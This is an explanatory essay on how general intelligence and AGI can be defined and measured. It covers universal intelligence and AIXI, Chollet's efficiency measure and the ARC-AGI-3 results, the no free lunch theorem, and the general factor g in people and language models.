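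The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays only chess and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher by picking up easy patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They note that much of the brain is "quite specialized" for processing information from the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. That fits Hassabis's reply to LeCun, since people can be general in Hassabis's sense without having much universal intelligence.

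### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with K equal to 3, 5 and 8. A narrow agent earns full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a broad agent does fairly well in A and very well in B and C.

| Environment | K | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.9 |
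| C | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.125** | **0.107** |

The narrow agent scores higher, even though it is useless in two of the three environments, because A has 78 percent of the weight. Deep Blue's low score therefore depends partly on which game it plays. An equally narrow machine built for a much simpler game could score far higher.

The ranking also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, would give chess a very low complexity. If another machine swapped the complexities of A and B, the same narrow agent would score about 0.031 and the same broad agent about 0.135, more than four times as high.

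Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines can add no more than the length of that program to K. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. But a fixed number of bits can still make a large difference to the weights, since adding just ten bits to K divides a weight by 1,024.

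Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of weights give AIXI a score near zero. AIXI built on an ordinary machine will choose some first action. One can then choose weights that give 99.9 percent of the total to a world where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under these weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that begins with any other action scores at least 0.999. The weights are eccentric, but they meet the theory's only requirement, which is that every computable environment gets some weight.

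Even with the scale unchanged, AIXI can score badly if it is itself built on an unfavorable machine. Such a machine can make AIXI start out nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never departs from it. What it observes while following the routine is exactly what it would observe in a normal world, so experience does not correct the belief. Depending on the routine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, the scale can be built on a machine that puts the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

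Prediction does not have this problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. A forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine sees the rain and learns from the mistake, but an agent that has to act sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can stay wrong about those it avoids.

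Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which reference machines are natural, so insisting on a natural one doesn't yet solve the problem. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find a stable set of probabilities based on how easily universal machines simulate one another, but no such set exists. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine would still leave someone to choose that machine, and it wouldn't easily rule out the bad cases. A bad machine can make AIXI keep to its routine whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet need only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the routine, which is low if the routine is to do nothing.

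Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. However, it has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, since it can then do as well as any agent could from there. More exploration may help some agents overcome bad assumptions, but measuring intelligence on the scale still requires choosing a machine.

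In practice, a tester can choose a reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested running agents in a large sample of randomly generated programs and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness set out to turn the definition into a workable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Such a test gives definite scores, but they depend on which machine the testers chose.

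*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to weight those environments by simplicity. The objection has some merit. Preferring simple explanations is a reasonable way for an agent to learn about its world, but it does not obviously follow that success in simple worlds should count for more when comparing two agents.

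None of this makes universal intelligence self-contradictory, but the score is incomplete until someone specifies a universal Turing machine, much as "general" is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks. Leike and Hutter similarly conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". Leaving the machine unspecified is the worse problem, because people can argue sensibly about whether surgery belongs on a list of tasks, but hardly anyone has a view about which universal Turing machine is right.

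### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He argues that a measure of intelligence must state its scope, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present. He also objects to measuring skill, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in the answers or training it on an enormous number of examples. Neither method shows that the system could cope with anything new.

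His measure asks how much a system gets out of what it has been given. It separates the system that learns from what the learning produces, which he calls a skill program. A method for training game-playing networks is a learning system, for example, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Intelligence belongs to the method and skill to the network. For a system and a chosen scope, intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope of:

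ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. The sum runs over the possible courses of training C that get the system to that level and weights each by its probability p(C), so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The human scope comes from ω, which is zero for tasks unrelated to human life.

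P stands for priors, the share of the information in the shortest good solution that the system already has before training. E stands for experience, the relevant information that training adds, counting only what is new to the system at each step. Suppose a lesson has a hundred steps, and a fast learner gets everything useful from the first ten while a slow learner needs all of them. The last ninety steps add to the slow learner's E but not to the fast learner's.

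Generalisation difficulty (GD) is how far the final test goes beyond the training. It is the share of the solution's information that is not contained in either the system's starting state or the shortest program that does perfectly in training. In Chollet's example with points on a line, the training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but this fails in the test, where −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. If the shortest rule had also worked in the test, GD would have been zero and the task would have required no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

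Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task where GD is 0.5, and both start with priors (P) of 0.1. The first needs experience (E) of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9. GD / (P + E) is then 1 for the first system and 0.5 for the second, so by this measure the first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both would get the same score on an exam at the end.

At the other extreme, a machine built with every human skill would have almost nothing left to learn, so GD would be close to zero on every task. Oddly, its measured intelligence would then be close to zero too, though it would easily be an AGI under OpenAI's charter. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right. Chollet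 wanted a definition that would be useful for research, and does not claim to have found the one true definition.

Like universal intelligence, the measure can't be computed exactly, because it uses the length of the shortest program for a task. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that it is also just as subjective, because both measures treat intelligence as a property of software when what the software achieves depends on its hardware and surroundings. Bennett would assess the software, hardware and surroundings together, and call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. This avoids choosing weights, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked, because each system can do something the other can't, as with a good cook and a good chess player.

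Chollet's measure depends on a reference machine, as Bennett says, but usually much less than Legg and Hutter's does. If changing the machine makes a program ten bits longer, Legg and Hutter's formula divides an environment's weight by 1,024. Chollet's formula uses ratios between lengths, so if the solution is 10,000 bits long, ten bits change a ratio by about a tenth of a percent. The effect could still be large for very short solutions, or for a machine with the answers built in.

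### ARC-AGI-3

No one can apply Chollet's formula to a real system, so he also made a test. Each of the original ARC-AGI puzzles from 2019 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early, such as that objects persist, some things pursue goals, and shapes can be inside one another. This is meant to keep test-takers' prior knowledge roughly equal, so that differences in score reflect differences in learning.

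That became harder as companies trained models on more and more puzzles of the same kind. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe this as a new form of overfitting, in which a model can adapt to new puzzles only in areas that its training has covered well. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or which benchmark it was taking.

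ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. An easy first level lets the player discover the basic idea, and later levels add to it. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practice on the public games helps less.

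The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so if people need 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the total cannot exceed 100 percent.

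For its human baseline, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public played 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dataset with 458 participants.) Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

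The statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The forum user momom2 complains that this procedure guarantees a high human score, that squaring the ratio penalizes any performance below it, and that the cap hides any performance above it. These criticisms of the headline comparison are fair, but they do not explain why leading models did so badly at first. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent.

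The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and examines what went wrong in 160 runs. Most often, a model identified what an action did but could not work out how the game worked. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game while incorrectly treating clicks as teleporting its piece. It never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule, involving matching shapes and pushing.

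### Astra's results and what they measure

Limited memory was part of the problem. ARC Prize's standard interface lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

Astra's two scores, 62.7 percent with the standard interface and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's adapter, reflect the same difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard interface. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

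Astra's score on the standard interface is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because that interface is the same for all of them. Its score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing it with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. However, ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard interface, and it now publishes both results.

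*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with an adapter. It needed on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. The result is more impressive because the baseline excludes people who failed to finish. Tufa Labs won the separate public competition with 72.56 percent. The organisers exclude systems built specially for the games from their official leaderboard, because part of the intelligence in such a system comes from its designers.

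It is less clear how much this shows about intelligence in Chollet's sense. The number of actions reasonably approximates experience *within* a game, but experience is only one part of the formula. Astra also had knowledge from its training, and nobody has measured how much that helped. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers should not use a test of this kind on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, which would rule out every large language model. The designers try to limit this problem by making the games so unfamiliar that extra knowledge is of little use. Some models kept mistaking games for Tetris, which suggests that extra knowledge can even hinder them. Still, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) is right to caution that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same ideas or revising the same guesses.

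Astra was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the benchmark. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

In April, ARC Prize offered its human results as evidence that AGI did not yet exist, but it did not treat Astra's later success as evidence that AGI had arrived. These positions can be consistent, just as an eye test can show that someone shouldn't drive without being able to show that they can. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

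ARC Prize's main reason is that the games are a small world where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal that the player can reach. Much of what people learn to do is not like this. Someone learning to run a restaurant, for example, faces customers who change their minds, and has to decide what counts as doing well. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

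## What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Critics who call AGI impossible often rely on the no free lunch theorem, a result about methods of learning from examples and searching for good solutions. If every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other, including guessing. The theorem is correct, but it counts against AGI only if AGI means doing well on every possible problem.

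### The theorem

David Wolpert published the version about learning in 1996. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version about search, which means trying options one at a time to find a good one, as a chemist might test mixtures for a new drug. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses it like this:

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

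A and B are any two search methods, and f is a problem, meaning a function that gives each option a value. m is the number of options tried, and Φ scores what the method has found after m tries. E is the expected score, and the sum runs over every possible f with equal weight.

In the version about learning, f is the rule that gives each input its correct label, and only inputs the learner has not seen count towards its score. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof. If there are k possible labels and all rules are equally likely, the labels a learner has seen provide no information about the rest. Every learner therefore gets (k − 1)/k of the unseen labels wrong on average, which is half when the labels are yes and no.

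Suppose someone new to a town wants to know when a shop opens. There are four times to visit: weekday mornings, weekday afternoons, weekend mornings and weekend afternoons. The shop is either open or closed at each, which makes 16 possible timetables. The newcomer finds it open on a weekday morning and a weekday afternoon but closed on a weekend morning. Two timetables still fit. Either the shop opens only on weekdays, or it opens at every time except weekend mornings. They differ only on weekend afternoons, which the newcomer hasn't tried. If all 16 timetables were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, and any way of choosing between them has a 50 percent chance of being right. The same is true whatever the newcomer sees on the first three visits.

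Suppose that shops in this town keep only six simple timetables: always open, always closed, weekdays only, weekends only, mornings only and afternoons only. (These are the functions of two yes/no inputs that are constant or depend on a single input.) Three visits are enough to identify the timetable, so a newcomer who assumes the timetable is simple will always predict correctly. In the example, the shop must be closed on weekend afternoons.

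The same assumption does badly on other timetables. Here is how often this newcomer would be right about weekend afternoons after trying the other three times:

| Timetables | Number | Right about weekend afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 |
| Identical to a simple one except on weekend afternoons | 6 | 0 |
| Others, where no simple timetable fits the first three visits | 4 | 2 |
| **All** | **16** | **8** |

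The newcomer has to guess on the last four timetables. These form two pairs that differ only on weekend afternoons, so the newcomer gets half of them right. Some of the failures are quite realistic, since plenty of shops open at all times except weekend afternoons, and the newcomer would expect such a shop to be open then too.

An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. The theorem implies that no inductive bias is better than any other on average across all possible problems. For example, Wolpert and Macready show that someone looking for the highest point in a landscape would do as well by heading downhill as uphill, averaged over all possible landscapes. Heading uphill works better in real landscapes because high ground is usually near other high ground, but in most possible landscapes the height of one spot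 has nothing to do with the height of the next.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, in which researchers hold back some of their data and keep whichever method predicts it best. Keeping the method that predicts it *worst* would work equally well on average over all problems. Hardly any scientist would do this, but Wolpert says nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that makes it a mistake.

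### From the theorem to AGI

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorem to argue against AGI in a 2022 podcast interview. He said that no learning method can outperform all others on all tasks, so a method must be good at some things and bad at others, or else "mediocre at everything". Richards was right that AGI is impossible if it means a system that is good at literally anything. In the shop example, nobody can be right about more than 8 of the 16 timetables, however intelligent they are.

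However, he conceded that the proof covers all possible tasks, and that these are very different from the tasks people care about. He had no proof about the tasks people care about. He suspected, as he thought LeCun did, that one system could be good at a remarkably wide range of things but not at everything people might want from AI. He also accepted that a system could be as general as a person, and perhaps more general.

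Richards had doubts about broader systems because networks at the time learned a new task better after training on similar tasks than after training on a mixture of everything. That is a reason to expect specialised training to help, but the result is unsurprising when the amount of training is fixed, since relevant practice usually helps more than irrelevant practice. It doesn't show how good a broadly trained system can become with more training, or whether such a system could build specialised tools for itself, as Steven Byrnes suggested in reply.

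The theorem gives no reason to prefer specialised methods either. On average over all possible problems, a method designed for weather forecasting does no better than guessing. If the theorem showed that broad intelligence is impossible, it would show the same about narrow intelligence. Specialising helps only when a method's assumptions suit the problems it is used on, and a broad system can work for the same reason if its problems have enough in common.

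### Worlds where some problems are likelier than others

Wolpert weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool, and he never claimed that they are equally likely in reality. He warns critics that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular method. The weights have to favour the problems that the method is good at. For example, in a town with only simple timetables, someone who always predicted the opposite of what a simple timetable implies would be wrong every time.

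Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally if and only if problems that contain the same values in different places are always equally likely. Two timetables with the same number of open times are one example of such problems.

Suppose the newcomer just wants to find the shop open as soon as possible. It opens at exactly two of the four times, and it was closed on a weekday morning. If every such timetable is equally likely, the shop has a two-thirds chance of being open at each of the three remaining times, so it does not matter which one the newcomer tries next. If the timetable is simple, the shop must open either only at weekends or only in the afternoons. Both timetables include weekend afternoons, so the shop is certain to be open then.

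Few sets of problems contain every rearrangement of their members. In this example, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of timetables do. Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) proves that search methods perform equally well only in a few extreme cases. This gives defenders of AGI only limited support, because a digital computer can handle only finitely many numbers.

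Showing that a single learner can succeed broadly also requires an assumption about which problems are likely. Lattimore and Hutter assume that simple rules are likelier than complicated ones. They measure a rule's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates its output, as the universal intelligence measure does. Suppose the sky has been blue every day for a thousand years. Treating all possible sequences of colors as equally likely makes the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, while a preference for simple rules makes blue far more likely.

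With this preference built into the weights, they prove that some learner beats guessing on average, though possibly by very little, and they call this result "extremely weak". They prove a much stronger result for a learner that always adopts the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If those examples are a small random sample from a large, easily described set of cases, the learner's error rate is at most about 2K/T, where K is the complexity of the true rule in bits and T is the number of training examples. The bound is the same whatever the rule is about. With a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the learner would get at most about 2 percent of the remaining cases wrong, apart from some small constants.

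The training examples must be varied. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a rule that labels each string of four binary digits by its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. Also, no computer can run their learner exactly, because it would have to find shortest programs, which ordinary data compression can only approximate.

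Wolpert replies that this work assumes a particular set of weights, so it is consistent with the theorem. He is right, but the assumption is modest given how much follows from it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning requires only that the world have some structure, of whatever kind. Without such structure, general intelligence would be "essentially futile", which contradicts experience.

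In answer to the appeal to experience, Wolpert's paper suggests that a method's past success is no guide to its future success unless we assume something about the universe. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. It is a deep problem, but it gives us no more reason to doubt that a machine could be general than to doubt that bread will be nourishing tomorrow.

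Simplicity helps less with search than with learning. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider problems with one right answer and no clues, such as guessing the code of a combination lock. A six-digit code takes only about 20 bits to describe, but finding it among a million possible codes takes about 500,000 tries on average, however clever the guesser is.

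Some problems are simple to describe but very slow to solve. Everitt and colleagues prove that, because of such problems, the expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of options, even when simple problems are likelier. They caution against making too much of this result, because the proportion could be tiny and differ greatly between methods.

### Evidence from real data

Mathematics can't settle whether the problems people care about have the kind of structure that learners need. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this on real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They trained neural networks on photographs and on tables of records, then used the trained networks to compress the correct labels. On most datasets the labels took up much less space, even counting the size of the network. Random labels would rarely compress like this, since at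 most one random string in 512 has a description even 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained a type of network designed for images on tables, including data for predicting flight delays. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column. Networks of this type rely on neighbouring pixels being related, as they are in a photograph, but here the arrangement meant nothing. The networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to the networks' preference for simple rules, which suits flight records as well as it suits photographs.

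Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave number sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate them. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, were more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences than complicated ones.

This is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many seemingly unrelated real problems. It is weaker evidence about *all* the problems that matter, because people mostly collect and publish datasets where they expect to find a pattern.

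The same paper has a calculation that is compatible with Wolpert's result on cross-validation, though the two may seem to conflict. If someone used 20,000 held-back examples to choose the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back ones. Held-back examples show fairly accurately how good a model is, but if all possible problems were equally likely, they would usually show that every model was little better than guessing.

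### Limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues object that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This argument is separate from the theorem, although they present it as a restatement. The theorem would apply even to a machine with unlimited energy, and Wolpert and Macready count only the options a method tries, not the time it takes. The argument from limited resources is also harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on giving equal weight to bizarre problems.

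The argument works well when tasks have little in common. Someone with four free hours a day can't spend four on the violin and four on Japanese. Storing unrelated facts is similar, since a list of phone numbers for two cities takes about twice the space of a list for one.

Many tasks, however, require some of the same skills. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, 80 of which go to skills that all ten require, such as reading. Training ten separate specialists takes 1,000 units, while training one system to do all ten tasks takes 80 + (10 × 20) = 280. If the specialists shared 280 units equally, each would get only 28 of the 100 it needed. For someone who needs only one of the tasks, a specialist takes less training, at 100 units instead of 280.

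The recent history of machine learning suggests that the overlap is often large. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers used to design different programs for images, language and other kinds of data, but now increasingly use a single type of network, the transformer, for all of them. Engineers may still need to train a separate transformer for each field, but they no longer have to invent a new method of learning for each one.

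A finite system could not master infinitely many tasks if each one required even a small fixed amount of extra resources, however much the tasks overlapped. Some infinite sets of tasks avoid this problem, such as the infinitely many sums that children can do with the method of addition they learn at school, given enough paper. A system that learns new tasks as they arise also avoids the problem, because it needs energy only for the finite number of tasks it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they want to replace AGI with a goal based on adaptation.

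The argument also doesn't determine how good a general system can be. A specialist with the same resources may play better chess, but the general system may still play well enough. A machine with twice the resources can also devote as much to each of two tasks as a smaller machine devotes to one. Limited resources therefore force a choice between breadth and skill only when the total is fixed, and only to the extent that the tasks don't overlap.

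### Brains as Turing machines

In a reply to LeCun quoted by The Decoder, Hassabis said the architecture of a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He called human brains and AI foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, "approximate Turing Machines". Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the same objection to Elon Musk.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other if it receives that machine's rules as input. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal, and so would a patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper, who could work through any program by hand.

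Universality is a real kind of generality that most devices lack, but a machine can be universal without being at all intelligent. With unlimited storage, a home computer from 1982 could eventually run any program that a modern data centre can, provided somebody supplied the program. To learn a function, rather than just compute it with a supplied program, a machine has to find such a program from examples or experience.

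Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A program that checks a 20-digit code is a few lines long, and any computer can run it instantly. Someone who doesn't know the code, and gets no clue from a wrong guess, faces 10²⁰ possibilities. At a billion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 1,600 years on average.

Hassabis allowed for unlimited time, memory and data, but his claim is still too strong if he meant it literally. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can generate a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable, because this procedure generates it, but the program gets every digit wrong. So no computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence. AIXI avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. Hassabis could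 correctly make the weaker claim that a universal machine can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program and enough memory.

Foundation models are also less like Turing machines than a person with endless paper is. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does limited computation for each input and can take in only a limited length of text. Writing out its reasoning lets it compute for longer, but the length limit remains. Hassabis's word "approximate" may cover this, since every physical computer has finite memory.

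In response to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal. Even if they are, they argue, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but this is not a weakness specific to humans. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 yes/no facts must cover about 1.1 trillion combinations, so storing it would usually take about 1.1 trillion bits. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so no learner of any kind could predict their unseen answers better than by guessing.

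A better test of human generality is how many problems people can learn to solve when the problems do have a pattern. They certainly can't learn all of them unaided. Suppose someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The pictures would contain as much information as before, and a short program could restore them if the rearrangement followed a simple rule. Most people would probably never learn to recognise a friend in the scrambled pictures by eye, although some could work out the rule and write the program.

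## Whether a single general ability exists in people and in AI systems

People can learn to solve many kinds of problems, perhaps with one ability that helps with all of them, or perhaps with many separate abilities. Psychologists have argued about this for over a century, mainly because of a statistical pattern in test scores called the general factor, or g. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models.

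### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes mentally. A correlation measures this link. It is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

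Factor analysis reduces many scores to a few underlying dimensions. Principal component analysis is a similar method that is easier to follow. Suppose a group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Variance measures how spread out scores are, and if we rescale each test to have a variance of 1, the total is 4. The first component is the weighted combination of the four scores that captures as much of this total as possible. In this example, it weights the tests equally, and its variance is 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5, or 62.5 percent of the total. If the tests were uncorrelated, no combination could capture more than 1, or 25 percent.

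The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 54 percent of the variance. Factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each test, so it gives 50 percent in both cases. In human studies, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. If some of a thousand pocket calculators were faulty, and the ones that added better also divided and found square roots better, their scores would have a strong general factor, but every calculator would still be narrow. The scores of a thousand identical polymaths would have no general factor, because they would not differ. "General" therefore has a clear meaning in psychology, but it doesn't mean the breadth that most definitions of AGI require.

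### What could produce it

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of AGI is meaningless but accepts g, which he compares to horsepower. A car's horsepower is a real quantity that predicts much of the car's performance, but it isn't a part of the engine and doesn't explain how the car moves. Similarly, many features of the brain could contribute to g without any of them being g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) similarly distinguishes psychometric g, which summarises test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them.

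Several different mechanisms could produce the correlations of 0.5 in the example. The simplest is a common cause. If half the variance in each score comes from one shared source and the other half from sources unique to that test, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Spearman thought the shared source was a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and others have proposed a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain.

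Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on a set of tests can all correlate without a cause common to every test. If the mind has a huge number of small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about half their processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With four tests, only one process in sixteen contributes to all of them, and that fraction soon becomes negligible as more tests are added.

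Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory in 2016. They think some processes matter for far more tests than others. Nearly every test requires people to concentrate and keep a goal in mind, whereas only some require them to handle words or shapes. Weakness in a widely used process can also limit how much other processes help. Someone who keeps losing track of a puzzle's instructions gets little benefit from excellent spatial skills. On this theory, g summarises the effect of several overlapping processes.

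Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains g by the way abilities develop. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow and remember what people say. Abilities that were unrelated at first can become correlated by helping one another grow. In a simple version, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a contribution from each of the others:

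xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (sum of the other abilities)

Here xᵢ is the final level of an ability, Kᵢ is its natural limit and M is the strength of the help. If four abilities have equally variable, unrelated natural limits and M is 0.16, their final levels correlate at about 0.5. The first component again accounts for about 62.5 percent of the variance, although the model includes nothing like a general ability.

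The case for a common cause is still serious. According to Krakauer, independently designed sets of tests yield general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95. People's scores on g also predict their job performance, education and health, and researchers have found a general factor even in mice. This is good evidence that g does not depend on which puzzles psychologists happened to choose. But it doesn't rule out the alternatives, because the general factors would also correlate if both sets of tests sampled widely from the same pool of processes, or if they measured abilities that had developed together.

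Changing one ability and observing the others would be more informative. If mutualism is right, teaching a child one skill should gradually improve related ones. If the skills instead share a common cause, the related ones should improve only if the teaching affects that cause. The choice between these theories matters less for AGI than it may seem to, because a person with many overlapping abilities could in principle learn as wide a range of tasks as a person with one master ability.

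### Factor studies of language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac began with scores for 3,862 language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed models that were too similar to others, since including them would have been like testing the same person several times. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, much higher than in people.

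Part of the difference may come from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores are unusually reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests also overlapped. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, and scores on its European and American history questions correlated at 0.97. None of the tests covered spatial ability or short-term memory. A fairer comparison is with verbal tests in people, which correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60. The models' figure is still higher, but by much less.

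Other studies have used different models and benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found several factors, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's study each found a single factor.

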